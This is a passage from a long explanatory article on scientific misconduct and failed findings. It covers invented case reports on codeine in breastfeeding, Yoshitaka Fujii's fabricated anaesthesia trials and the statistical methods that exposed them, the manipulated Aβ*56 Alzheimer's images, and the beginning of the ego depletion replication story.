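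Besides "Baby boy blue", the only comparable case studies Juurlink knew of were the *Lancet* report and the two columns that retold it. A doctor who looked up the subject would have found four publications that appeared to support one another, but they described only two infants, one of them imaginary, and all four came from Koren's group. At least one court case and a doctoral thesis have cited "Baby boy blue".

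*The New Yorker* made Rieder's admission public in January 2026. In February the journal added notices to all 138 articles in the series saying that the cases were fictional. The detection lag for "Baby boy blue" was therefore more than 15 years. Readers could not have detected the invention from the text, and the people who knew about it included a co-author and, for the last few years, the theory's leading critic. The correction lag was only about a month, because the journal had nothing left to investigate once the admission was public.

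The journal's editor, Joan Robinson, defended it in AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction*, saying that all or almost all of the cases illustrated well-known conditions, such as congenital syphilis or hepatitis C, for which nobody would cite a single patient as evidence. The citation figures mostly support her claim, since Western Standard reports a total of 218 citations for the 138 articles, an average of fewer than two each. But "Baby boy blue" described a reaction whose existence was disputed, so a single case mattered a great deal.

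Investigative Journalism Bureau's *'Deeply troubling'* counted at least 117 citations in peer-reviewed publications and at least 2,194 further papers citing those, and concluded that the fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies. That overstates the harm, because a paper can cite another without relying on everything that paper cites. The investigation is more convincing on how the journal labelled the cases. From 2001 until at least 2012 the journal described them as "short clinical examples" drawn from survey findings, and its instructions to authors did not explicitly mention fictional cases until 2015.

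The notices also introduced an error. Farah Abdulsatar, a paediatrician at Western University in Ontario, says her case was real and the journal has now labelled it as fiction. She would have preferred the editors to check each paper. Juurlink wants the journal to retract "Baby boy blue" because it presented an invented patient as a real one and the science behind it has been discredited. At the time of the investigation, the journal had retracted none of the 138.

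### What the retraction leaves open

*The Lancet* retracted the report because of what it omitted. The notice does not address whether the conclusion was wrong or whether doctors should change their advice, so both sides can still claim that the evidence supports them. Two of Koren's co-authors, J. Steven Leeder and Andrea Gaedigk, still maintain that nursing mothers should avoid codeine except as a second choice for pain that nothing else controls. On 16 November 2026, days before the retraction, they published a 14-page reply to Juurlink, arguing that he gives too little weight to how mothers' and babies' bodies develop and work.

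Some other evidence supports caution, but it is weak. In 2008 Koren's group reported that 17 of 72 babies whose mothers took codeine while breastfeeding had become sedated or breathed abnormally. The mothers had all phoned Motherisk for advice about the drug, so worried parents were probably over-represented. Only three of the 72 patients had extra copies of the gene. Zipursky and Juurlink reviewed the other published reports and found that most relied on parents' recollections or gave no drug concentrations.

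Health Canada says its 2008 assessment also drew on other case reports and data. But it is now reviewing the science, and Canada's Drug Agency expects to publish a systematic review in autumn 2027. British health authorities still recommend against codeine during breastfeeding, according to the Breastfeeding Network's *Codeine and Breastfeeding*. Anderson and Hannam want regulators to reconsider the restriction, but would still have staff watch for drowsiness and slow breathing in babies whose mothers take codeine, as staff do when mothers take other opioids.

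Avoiding codeine also has drawbacks. Zipursky and Juurlink say that doctors increasingly prescribe stronger opioids instead, such as oxycodone and hydromorphone, which may put mothers at greater risk of addiction. Juurlink also told Retraction Watch that millions of babies have gone without breast milk because their mothers were taking opioids, but gave no data to support that number.

The retraction does not explain how Tariq Jamieson died. Juurlink believes the blood levels are possible only if someone gave the baby the medicine directly, and says he does not know who or why. Rani Jamieson rejects this as an accusation without evidence and points out that the police and the coroner investigated at the time. Toxicology can make one route unlikely without establishing what happened. The Ontario coroner's office told Global News that it is still investigating and will not determine the manner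 of death until it has finished.

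## Yoshitaka Fujii's fabricated drug trials

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published fabricated clinical trials for about two decades. Many of them tested drugs against nausea and vomiting after surgery, which are common and unpleasant but seldom dangerous. Other anaesthetists published statistical evidence against him in April 2000, but journals did not begin retracting his papers until 2012. As with the codeine report, most of the delay came after detection, but Fujii kept publishing during that time.

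### Results that agreed too well

Many of Fujii's trials tested granisetron, which prevents vomiting by blocking a serotonin receptor. He also published on other subjects, including muscle relaxants and the diaphragm muscles of dogs. By 2002 he was first author of almost 70 randomised trials on postoperative nausea, with more than 7,200 patients in total, according to Martin Tramèr's *The Fujii story* (2013). The nausea trials were all small and similar in size, and their results were nearly identical.

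Kranke, Apfel and Roewer (2000) called these results "incredibly nice" in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*, a letter to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia*. They had noticed that side effects were almost always equally common in every treatment group. They based their calculation on the number of patients with headaches in 21 of the trials.

Their argument relies on the fact that random samples differ by chance even when nothing else separates them. Suppose that 10% of patients get a headache whether they take the drug or a placebo, and that a trial has 30 patients in each group. The average is three headaches per group, but the probability of exactly k headaches is

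P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9³⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 30. This gives 4.2% for no headaches, 14.1% for one, 22.8% for two, 23.6% for three and 17.7% for four. Two groups match if both have none, or both have one, and so on, so the probability of a match is the sum of the squares:

0.042² + 0.141² + 0.228² + 0.236² + 0.177² + … ≈ 0.17

Identical counts in a single trial are unremarkable, since this happens about 17% of the time. But the chance of identical counts in each of ten independent trials is about 2.5 in 100 million.

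The result depends on how common the side effect is. If only 1% of patients had headaches, most groups of 30 would have none, and two groups would match about 60% of the time. Ten matches in a row would then happen about 0.6% of the time, which is suspicious but far from conclusive.

Fujii could not use this defence, because he had put the headache rate at about 10% in his published reply. He wrote that the incidence therefore seemed identical, "but it was true", and asked how much evidence anyone needed. He confused the underlying rate with the counts. Two groups with the same risk of headache will usually have different numbers of headaches.

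Apfel later put the probability of Fujii's data at roughly seven in a billion, according to Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012). Even among 100,000 researchers with as many trials as Fujii, the chance that any honest one would get data this unlikely by luck is less than one in a thousand. The calculation can't distinguish fraud from a systematic mistake in recording side effects, but either would have justified asking for the patient records.

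### Why the warning led to nothing

*Anesthesia & Analgesia* printed the letter beside Fujii's reply and took no further action. It then published 11 more of his papers. Steven Shafer, who later became editor, apologised in 2012 for the journal's "inadequate response" and said it should have followed up with Fujii's institution.

Kranke and his colleagues worked in Germany and had no authority to inspect anyone's records. An editor could have asked Fujii for his data and, if he refused, written to his employer. The employer could have opened an inquiry, and the hospitals where he claimed to have treated patients could have said whether the trials took place. But his papers listed seven institutions, and Tramèr thinks this may be why none felt responsible for him. Apfel also wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration, its Japanese counterpart and the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists,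 but received either no answer or a brief acknowledgement.

The accusation was also muted. Kranke's group wrote only of "an underlying influence" on the data. According to Tramèr, editors and reviewers at leading anaesthesia journals did not want the group to say openly that something was wrong.

In 2001 the group published a second warning, a meta-analysis pooling the results of many trials. Fujii had conducted about two thirds of its 27 granisetron trials, and he reported a much stronger effect than anyone else. An accompanying editorial suggested that his patients may have started with a different risk of vomiting. That could explain a stronger effect, but not why the side-effect counts kept matching.

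Several anaesthesia journals stopped publishing Fujii in the following years. Tramèr infers that their editors had tacitly agreed to ignore the problem and reject his manuscripts. Fujii sent more of his work to journals of surgery, gynaecology, ophthalmology and ear, nose and throat medicine, whose reviewers had probably never heard of the dispute. Anaesthesia journals published nearly all his papers before 2000 but only about a third after 2005. The rejections protected those journals' readers, but his earlier papers remained in the literature and his new ones reached readers who knew less about him.

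### Guidelines that omitted Fujii and reviews that included him

Tramèr sat on the panel that wrote the first international guidelines on postoperative nausea. When it met in 2002, some members proposed not citing Fujii. Others asked whether the panel had any right to disregard a colleague's work without an investigation. The panel left out his trials without explanation, although they made up almost the entire literature on granisetron. Nobody asked about the omission, not even Fujii or the drug's manufacturer.

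By the time the panel met again in 2005, Fujii had published another 20 trials on the subject. Eight of them tested ramosetron, a newer drug that no one else had tested for this purpose. The panel left the drug out of its guidelines to avoid citing him. This kept doctors who followed the guidelines from relying on his data, but other researchers got no warning.

Some of those researchers pooled his trials. A 2006 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, included 69 references to Fujii. The review cautioned that the trials probably overstated granisetron's effect. One of its authors was John Carlisle, a British hospital anaesthetist who later did more than anyone else to expose Fujii. As late as 2012, Tang and Malone kept 14 of Fujii's trials in a meta-analysis. They defended the trials on the grounds that the criticism seemed to come from one group of authors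 and that no journal had retracted the papers.

Carlisle (2012), in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, worked out how much Fujii's trials had distorted the evidence. Removing his data raised the estimated risk of vomiting on granisetron, relative to placebo, from 0.38 to 0.48. If 50 in 100 patients would vomit on placebo, the estimated number who would vomit on granisetron rises from 19 to 24, and on ramosetron from about 25 to about 33. Granisetron also no longer seemed to work especially well in combination with other drugs, an advantage that only Fujii had reported.

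Granisetron works, but less well than the pooled trials had suggested. Carlisle thought that the exaggeration might have cost health services a lot of money, since in Britain in 2009 a dose of granisetron cost £11.46 and a dose of metoclopramide, an older drug, cost 56 pence. But he estimated the savings from using metoclopramide instead by assuming that the two drugs work equally well, and in his analysis granisetron was still more effective. Apfel doubted that the trials had much influence on American patients. Fujii had claimed that the recommended dose of 1 mg was ineffective and that 3 mg was needed, but doctors did not switch to the higher dose.

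### Carlisle's analysis and the inquiry

In 2010 the journal *Anaesthesia* published an editorial questioning Fujii's results. Carlisle wrote to complain that Fujii's work still distorted the evidence, and the editor, Steve Yentis, challenged him to analyse it himself. Nautilus' *How the Biggest Fabricator in Science Got Caught* reports that Carlisle had no special expertise in statistics at the time.

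Carlisle examined 168 of Fujii's trials, published from 1991 to 2011. Much of his analysis used baseline data, such as the height, weight and blood pressure that researchers measure before treatment begins. Because trials assign patients to groups at random, any baseline differences between the groups are due to chance, and statisticians know how large they should usually be. An ordinary p-value shows whether a difference is surprisingly large, but Carlisle also tested whether it was surprisingly small. He compared side-effect rates too, and checked Fujii's figures against those of other investigators. For some results, he calculated odds of around 10⁻³³ that they came from real experiments.

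The second 2012 paper repeated the comparison that Kranke's group had made, but with other researchers' trials as a control. Side-effect rates were identical between groups in 128 of 159 comparisons (81%) in Fujii's trials, compared with 12 of 102 (12%) in trials by others. This is stronger evidence than a calculation alone, because using a control avoids having to assume a true rate of side effects.

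Meanwhile, in spring 2011, Fujii submitted a manuscript to the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*, whose editors suspected plagiarism. Shafer analysed the numbers and thought fraud very likely. The editors asked Fujii for proof of ethical approval, found his answer unsatisfactory and contacted his employer, Toho University in Tokyo, which opened an inquiry into nine papers in September. The head of the hospital where Fujii claimed to have done the work knew of only one of the studies. Toho dismissed him at the end of February 2012, less than a year after the manuscript arrived, following inquiries that any editor could have made in 2000.

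Toho dismissed Fujii because eight of the nine studies lacked ethical approval, so the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* (2019) is too generous in crediting Carlisle's method with the dismissal as well as the retractions. Carlisle's analysis probably mattered more for the rest of Fujii's papers. In April 2012, 23 journal editors jointly asked the institutions Fujii had named to determine whether his studies were authentic.

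The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, which had received Apfel's warning years before, ran the main investigation. Its chairman, Koji Sumikawa, said no single institution could easily have established what happened, according to Neatorama's *Japanese Doctor Fabricated 172 Science Papers* (2012). His committee interviewed people who had worked with Fujii and tried to find laboratory notebooks, patient records and raw data.

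The committee examined 212 of Fujii's 249 known papers and concluded that 172 contained fabricated data. It found no evidence of fraud in three and could not decide about the other 37, according to Retraction Watch's *Does anesthesiology have a problem?*. The 172 included 126 randomised trials that the committee considered wholly invented, as if someone "sat at a desk and wrote a novel about a research idea". Popular Science's *Japanese Anesthesiologist Completely Faked 172 Papers* (2012) adds that Fujii had listed some co-authors without consulting them and forged their signatures.

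Journals eventually retracted 183 papers, a record at the time. The institutions had separately investigated the 192 papers in the editors' request and accepted nine as authentic. For the other 183, they found either no original data or no evidence of ethical approval. Most of these papers were probably fabricated, but those findings don't prove that all of them were.

The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology*, which Tramèr edited, retracted its 12 Fujii papers in 2013, about 13 years after 11 of them had appeared between 1998 and 2000. Some journals took longer. A Stanford University list includes a December 2016 Retraction Watch headline about a publisher preparing to withdraw four papers "flagged years ago". The society did not finish investigating Yuhji Saitoh, a frequent Fujii co-author, until 2017. It found clear ethics violations in ten of about 40 papers and requested nine further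 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Society recommends 9 retractions for co-author of researcher with record number* (2017).

### False alarms

Carlisle's original calculation was inaccurate when papers rounded their averages heavily, a flaw that he and a co-author later corrected. If two groups of 30 patients have average ages of 42.6 and 43.4, and the paper reports both as 43, the groups seem to match perfectly. If ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and papers round the averages to whole years, about 15% of honest trials of this size will report the same average age for both groups.

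In *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables*, Carlisle and Dexter dealt with this by simulating many random trials and rounding their results in the same way. This weakened the case against individual papers, as the number of Fujii's trials with a probability below 0.00001 fell from 24 to 12. It hardly affected the case against his work as a whole, because 102 of the 158 trials they tested still had a probability below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about eight.

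In 2017 Carlisle applied the approach to 5,087 trials from eight journals. For each baseline variable, he calculated a p-value for the difference between groups. In an honest trial, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values bunched near 1 mean that the groups are too similar, and values near 0 mean that they are too different. To combine k of them, he converted each into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and used

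Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Nick Brown's *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (2017) illustrates this with ten p-values, nine of them between 0.75 and 0.95. None is unusual on its own, but a set this lopsided would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

Akst reported in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* that about 80 trials gave cause for concern. The cut-off was one in 10,000 (Retraction Watch, 2017), so chance would account for roughly one trial in a sample of this size. Chance therefore can't explain the 80, but innocent mistakes can explain some of them, as Carlisle himself said.

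Brown looked up three of the suspicious trials and found a possible innocent explanation for each:

- A hepatitis trial reported two liver scores and their total. The formula assumes independent variables, so it counted the same difference more than once. Leaving out the total raised the combined probability from 0.00002 to 0.001, and the two remaining scores were probably related as well.
- An epilepsy trial gave one group an average IQ of 92.0. Replacing it with 103.0 almost exactly reproduced the p-value that the authors had reported, so someone may have mistyped the number.
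- A psoriasis trial seems to have labelled standard deviations as standard errors, which are much smaller. Taken literally, the label implied that patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 80 years. Correcting it for the ages raised the combined probability from 0.006 to 0.79.

Brown chose only three trials, all with few variables, so they can't show how common false alarms are. He also suggested that groups that are too similar are better evidence of fabrication than ones that are too different. A forger wants the randomisation to look successful and has little reason to invent a difference that a reviewer might question.

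The method can also detect real problems that did not come from fraud. For example, it flagged PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, with a probability below 10⁻²¹. *The New England Journal of Medicine* investigated and retracted the paper, and the authors published a revised version. Carlisle lists it as the only case he had detected in which the cause was not deceit.

### Individual patient data

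Baseline averages give an investigator little data. A typical trial reports them for only five variables, while a spreadsheet with a row for each patient contains thousands of values. Someone who invents the rows has to produce believable patterns in all of them, and many forgers copy and paste, a habit that image checks also rely on.

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 manuscripts sent to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He looked for repeated sequences, impossible values, unusual final digits and averages that did not match the paper. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had spreadsheets, but in only 6 (2%) of the other 373. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to destroy its value, and counted 40 zombies among the trials with spreadsheets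 and 3 among those without.

The comparison exaggerates how much spreadsheets add, because at first Carlisle requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. But 137 of the 153 came after the journal began routinely requesting data from the countries that submitted the most trials, so prior suspicion can't explain most of the difference. The bigger weakness is that Carlisle made the judgements alone. He acknowledged that he may have been quicker to distrust work from some countries. His "false data" also included honest errors as well as fabrication.

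The study also showed that his earlier method, which checks baseline averages, would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data, even at a lenient cut-off of 0.01. Someone who avoids Fujii's mistakes in the summary table can still leave evidence of fabrication in the rows of patient data.

Summary figures alone are sometimes enough to raise suspicion. One manuscript reported 32 rates, such as 26 or 66 patients out of 100, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of this would be about one in four billion. In another case, Carlisle did not notice repeated sequences in a spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then said that a medical student had made up the data.

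Carlisle spent more than 24 hours checking the spreadsheet for one trial, which he had edited for publication before the journal asked for the data. The spreadsheet had 536 rows, and he saw the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. The journal published a statement of concern. More than a year after asking the authors' institution to investigate, it was still waiting for the result.

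Rejecting a false trial does not keep it out of the literature either. At least 24 of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published, three of them in *Anaesthesia*. For two of those three, the journal had worked with the authors to correct what seemed to be minor errors. Because journals treat submissions as confidential, *Anaesthesia*'s editors could not warn other journals about a manuscript they had rejected, and had to wait until it appeared in print.

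## The Aβ*56 paper on Alzheimer's disease

Carlisle could test Fujii's trials because clinical trials report numbers. Laboratory biologists often publish pictures as evidence, which require different methods to check. In March 2006 *Nature* published a paper on memory loss in Alzheimer's disease that depended heavily on such pictures. Nobody publicly questioned them for almost 16 years, although several laboratories had looked for the protein they showed, Aβ*56, without finding it. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024.

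### What the paper claimed

Amyloid-beta (Aβ) is a short protein fragment that collects in plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. According to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up drives the disease. But the amount of plaque is a poor guide to how much memory a patient has lost. Many researchers therefore suspected oligomers, small clumps of Aβ molecules that stay dissolved. Oligomers come in many sizes, and nobody knew which did the damage.

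Sylvain Lesné was a postdoctoral researcher in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. He and seven co-authors studied mice with a human gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. These mice begin to do worse on memory tests at about six months old, but they form abundant plaques only after 14 months. Lesné looked for a form of Aβ that appeared at six months and stayed at a steady level. The best match weighed 56 kilodaltons, about as much as twelve Aβ molecules, and the team named it Aβ∗56 ("A-beta star 56"). When colleagues injected the purified protein into the brains of healthy young rats, the rats' memory got worse.

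The evidence that Aβ∗56 existed came mainly from western blots. To make one, a researcher breaks up tissue in detergent, loads the samples side by side into a slab of gel and runs an electric current through it, which moves small proteins further than large ones. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest and can be made visible. Each sample produces a lane with a dark band wherever the antibody has stuck. A band's position indicates the protein's weight, and its darkness indicates roughly how much of the protein there is.

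The rat experiment provides less independent support than it seems to. Different people ran it, but Lesné had extracted and purified the protein they injected, and no one could tell from the rats' behaviour what was in the syringe. Another co-author analysed the purified material by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by mass. Vincent Marchesi, commenting online on *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (2006), objected that the analysis should have established how much of the material was Aβ and what else was in it. Chris Exley pointed out that the control rats had received only the carrier fluid. Since injected Aβ was already known to change rats' behaviour, he wanted a comparison with another form of Aβ.

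### The laboratories that could not find it

In 2006, Dominic Walsh, an Alzheimer's researcher, called the rat experiment the most compelling part of the study. He then looked for Aβ∗56 in spinal fluid and in the brains of mice and humans. Ashe sent him detailed protocols and joined conference calls to work out what his group was doing wrong, but he eventually gave up and concluded that the Aβ∗56 band was an artefact, though he did not suspect fraud. He described this in a comment on *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, a 2022 Alzforum report that drew replies from dozens of researchers. A group at the Uniformed Services University had tried for about a year and then "moved on to other things". Researchers at McGill, Melbourne and Düsseldorf had never clearly seen the band either.

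Most of these groups published nothing about it. Walsh and Dennis Selkoe, a prominent Alzheimer's researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reported failures in 2008 and 2009, but in papers whose titles were about other forms of Aβ. A reader checking whether anyone had confirmed the *Nature* paper could easily have missed them.

A failed experiment is hard to publish partly because it may be the experimenter's fault. Aβ is difficult to handle, and a band could be missing because of the wrong detergent or a poor antibody. Ashe believes that Aβ∗56 is unstable, which would make it easy to lose. One commenter on Alzforum had heard that it appeared only if a laboratory followed the original extraction protocol exactly, and wondered whether a protein that did so was real. To rule out bad technique, a laboratory would have to test its method on a sample known to contain the protein,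 and the obvious source of such samples was the laboratory whose claim was in doubt.

Ruling out every innocent explanation for a failed replication can take months, and the laboratory then has a negative result to publish. Journals and employers give more credit for new findings. The scientist may also offend a respected colleague who could later review their grant application.

A single failure to detect Aβ∗56 is weak evidence against it, but several together can be strong. Suppose Aβ∗56 is real and a competent laboratory has a 70% chance of detecting it. One laboratory will miss it 30% of the time, but five independent laboratories will all miss it only about once in 400 times. This calculation overstates the evidence if the laboratories all made the same mistake. Someone could have investigated that possibility too if the failures had been public, but each group knew mainly about its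 own.

A researcher at University College London recalled people at conferences discussing how difficult the work was to repeat, which helped those who attended. Meanwhile, according to one of the Düsseldorf researchers, reviewers repeatedly asked for a demonstration of Aβ∗56 in samples containing oligomers. The 2020 review article *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers* still described the protein as generally considered toxic to neurons and listed several other kinds of mice in which researchers had reported it.

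Companies have even less reason to publish a failure. In 2009 *Nature* published another Alzheimer's paper, from the biotechnology company Genentech, with Marc Tessier-Lavigne as its senior scientist. Nocera (2026), in *Bad Science*, reports that scientists inside and outside the company had trouble replicating a key element of it. By 2012 Genentech had quietly dropped the research programme based on the paper. Other researchers kept citing it, and it accumulated 816 citations over more than a decade.

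### How people recognise an altered blot

No two real bands are exactly alike. Each has a slightly irregular outline and lies on a grainy background with specks of dust and uneven staining. An analyst who suspects duplication enlarges the bands, adjusts the contrast and lays one over the other, often in a different colour. The analyst also flips, rotates and stretches them, because someone who copies a band may try to disguise it.

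Matching background grain in two images is hard to explain innocently, whereas a matching outline proves little. If an analyst divides the background into 40 patches, and each is equally likely to be lighter or darker than average, two unrelated images will agree on all 40 about one time in a trillion. Real patches aren't fully independent, and compressing an image file can create repeated patterns. Analysts therefore look for a match over a large area and prefer to use the original file.

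Splicing, or joining pieces of different images, can leave a straight edge where the background suddenly changes. Splicing isn't always dishonest, since authors may remove irrelevant lanes if they mark the join. Erasing a band tends to leave a patch that is too smooth. None of these signs can show who altered the image or whether the protein exists.

In the 2006 paper, one figure presented the same bands as two different control proteins, according to Alzforum. Researchers use control proteins to check that an experiment worked, and two different proteins should not produce identical bands. Ashe at first defended the images on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, arguing that bands close together on a gel can have similar shapes. The blog post *The amyloid Western blot* (2022) objected that *Science* magazine's investigation of the paper had not answered her argument,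 and that nobody had validated the method used to align the bands. Her argument could explain similar outlines, because neighbouring bands share the distortions of their lane, but it could not explain repeated background grain. She later accepted that several figures had been manipulated.

*Nature*'s reviewers in 2006 would have had little chance of noticing signs of image manipulation because, like most reviewers, they worked from finished figures. The *Journal of Cell Biology* had begun screening images after Rossner's discovery in 2002, but few other journals had done the same. Software can now do part of the work, but screening then meant paying someone to examine every figure by hand, and most editors thought the problem was rare. Co-authors did not have a much better chance of noticing. A University of Queensland researcher who had published with Lesné in 2017 told Alzforum that manipulation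 is generally hard to detect in a PDF without the raw images.

Image checks have since exposed problems in many other papers. Eliezer Masliah, a former neuroscience director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 32 retractions by November 2026, including 15 that year, according to Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026).

### From a chance discovery to the retraction

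In 2021 Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, was examining allegations about an experimental Alzheimer's drug from Cassava Sciences when he noticed complaints on PubPeer about Lesné's figures. He went on to flag 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of which concerned Aβ∗56. He found nothing suspicious in papers from Ashe's laboratory that Lesné had not co-authored. In January 2022 he alerted the NIH and the journals.

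Schrag also took his evidence to *Science*, where the journalist Charles Piller spent six months investigating. Two independent image analysts and several Alzheimer's researchers agreed that the figures had problems. Piller also learned that one of Lesné's former supervisors in France had withdrawn a manuscript they were writing together because he doubted some of the images. The manuscript was never published, so readers could not have known of his doubts.

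*Nature* posted a warning on the 2006 paper on 14 July 2022, a week before *Science* published its investigation. About six months had passed since Schrag's alert, roughly the point at which the National Academies' proposed 25-week limit would have called for a final decision. The retraction took nearly two more years. Ashe first argued for a correction, but later wrote on PubPeer that she took "ultimate responsibility" for the manipulated figures, according to the June 2024 news report *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer’s paper containing doctored images*. Lesné, Koh and colleagues' *Retraction Note* (2024) lists splicing, duplication and use of an eraser tool, and says the data could not be verified from the records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction. Lesné disagreed, and one author did not reply to the editors.

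In 2023 the University of Minnesota said it had cleared Lesné of misconduct over the *Nature* paper, though inquiries into his other work continued, News From The States reports. This is compatible with the paper's retraction, because US federal rules require evidence that a person falsified data intentionally, knowingly or recklessly for a finding of misconduct, while a journal can retract a paper without establishing who altered a figure or why.

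The university later warned journals of "data integrity concerns" in four of Lesné's papers, and he resigned effective March 2025, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). An opinion piece in the same newspaper, *Reflecting on yet another year of scientific fraud*, notes that the inquiry took two and a half years and recommended retracting only four of the 20 papers that critics had flagged. Schrag called the university's actions "inconsistent, incomplete, and delayed".

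Other journals retracted related papers later. *Science Signaling* retracted a 2017 paper on Aβ∗56 in 2025, over Lesné's objection, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Alzheimer’s Paper Retracted; Lipoic Acid and MS; Botched Autism Drug Rollout*. *Neurobiology of Aging* did not retract a 2011 paper until the end of March 2026, as Ars Technica's *What’s the deal with Alzheimer’s disease and amyloid?* (2026) reports. The journal was concerned that a figure in the 2011 paper duplicated one in the *Nature* paper, according to Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues' *Retraction notice to “Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers”* (2026). *Nature* had retracted its paper 21 months earlier.

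### Ashe's attempt to confirm the finding

Ashe has always maintained that the protein exists, and in 2022 she told Alzforum that her staff regularly detected it in some of their mice. But in 2019 her group had suggested that a band it had reported in human spinal fluid might come from fragments of a different protein, and had described how common laboratory reagents can create false bands.

Ashe's laboratory has since repeated the work without Lesné. In *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer’s dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (2025), Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe report that Aβ∗56 from the same type of mouse impairs memory in healthy mice. They also link the protein to dementia, using brain tissue from people who had died with Alzheimer's. These results suggest that Lesné's images may have misrepresented a real protein. But all three researchers work at Minnesota, and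 Ashe was named as an inventor on a patent application for Aβ∗56. According to the University of Reading's *Alzheimers theory undermined by accusations of manipulated data* (2022), researchers who had looked for the protein in human samples had not detected it. An independent laboratory would need to find it before the new results could outweigh such failures.

### Did the paper mislead the field?

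About 2,300 studies had cited the paper by July 2022, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, and nearly 2,500 had by June 2024, making it the most cited paper ever retracted at the time. Thomas Südhof, a neuroscientist and Nobel laureate at Stanford, said the obvious damage was wasted NIH money and "wasted thinking", because people had based their own experiments on the results. BioSpace's *Scientific Community Questions Anti-Amyloid Theory* credits the paper with helping to establish a field that received nearly $300 million from the NIH in 2021. GEN connects it to the $1.6 billion a year that the NIH was spending on all amyloid projects. Beth Stutzmann of Rosalind Franklin University said that false support for one theory makes it harder to fund the alternatives.

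Most of the Alzheimer's researchers who replied to Alzforum thought the damage was much smaller. Selkoe and Jeffrey Cummings made the same case in a letter to *Science*, which UsAgainstAlzheimer's summarises in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*. The amyloid hypothesis came largely from genetics, since families with inherited Alzheimer's have mutations that affect how the body makes Aβ. Other scientists had proposed in 1998 that oligomers were toxic. Ashe said in 2022 that no clinical trial had ever targeted the form of Aβ she studied. The drug lecanemab, which does target soluble clumps, grew out of work on a mutation that a Swedish group described in 2001.

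Several of these defenders had a stake in the answer. Walsh worked for Biogen, a partner in lecanemab, and others had founded a company to develop an oligomer drug. Still, the dates and drug targets are on record. The funding figures can't establish the opposite view, because they include much research that would have gone ahead without this paper. Even a commenter who wanted the field to abandon amyloid agreed that the suspect papers were only part of the oligomer literature.

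The paper had little influence despite its 2,500 citations, probably because many researchers cited it only as one more example of oligomers harming memory and didn't use Aβ∗56 in their own work. It most clearly harmed the laboratories that did try to use Aβ∗56, such as the group that lost a year.

Doubts about anti-amyloid drugs are a separate matter. In April 2026, a team led by Francesco Nonino pooled 17 trials of seven such drugs, with more than 20,000 patients, and found that removing amyloid brought little benefit that patients would notice, the Dong-A Ilbo newspaper reported. John Hardy, who helped propose the amyloid hypothesis, objected that the team had averaged the two newest drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, with older ones that had failed. The review included only one trial of lecanemab and one of donanemab.

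## Ego depletion and findings that fail without fraud

Fujii invented his patients, and someone altered the images in the Aβ*56 paper. A finding can also fail when researchers have honestly reported what they saw. A well-known example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so a person who has just used some of it has less for the next task. Psychologists introduced the idea in 1998, and many experiments seemed to confirm it. In 2016, a group of laboratories tested it together and found almost no effect.

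### From one experiment to 83 studies

In *Ego Depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) made some people eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates, then gave them unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up sooner than people who had not had to control what they ate. Puzzles have little to do with food, so the psychologists concluded that resisting chocolate and persisting at a puzzle may draw on the same inner resource. In two other experiments, making a meaningful personal choice also reduced persistence, and suppressing emotion worsened performance on anagrams. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) explain that the name "ego depletion" is a homage to Freud, who thought the self was partly composed of energy.

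The radish experiment was small, and its effect was very large. *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, a supplement to a later meta-analysis, lists it with 44 participants and an effect size (d) of 1.79, where 0.8 counts as large. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who did not have to resist the chocolate has about a 90% chance of persisting longer than a randomly chosen person who did. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

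Other psychologists ran their own versions with different pairs of tasks, and ego depletion came to have more apparent support than most ideas in psychology. In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 83 studies containing nearly 200 effects. They found an average effect of d = 0.62, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

### The problem with pooling published studies

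Pooling studies cancels out random error because some results are too high and others too low, but this only works if both kinds get published. In a study with 20 people per group, a common size in this literature, the observed d has to be at least 0.64 to reach significance. If journals had published only significant results from studies of that size, the published average would have exceeded 0.64 even if ego depletion did not exist. The real studies varied in size and some were not significant, so the similarity between 0.64 and 0.62 doesn't prove that selective publication produced the effect, but it does make an average of 0.62 weak evidence by itself.

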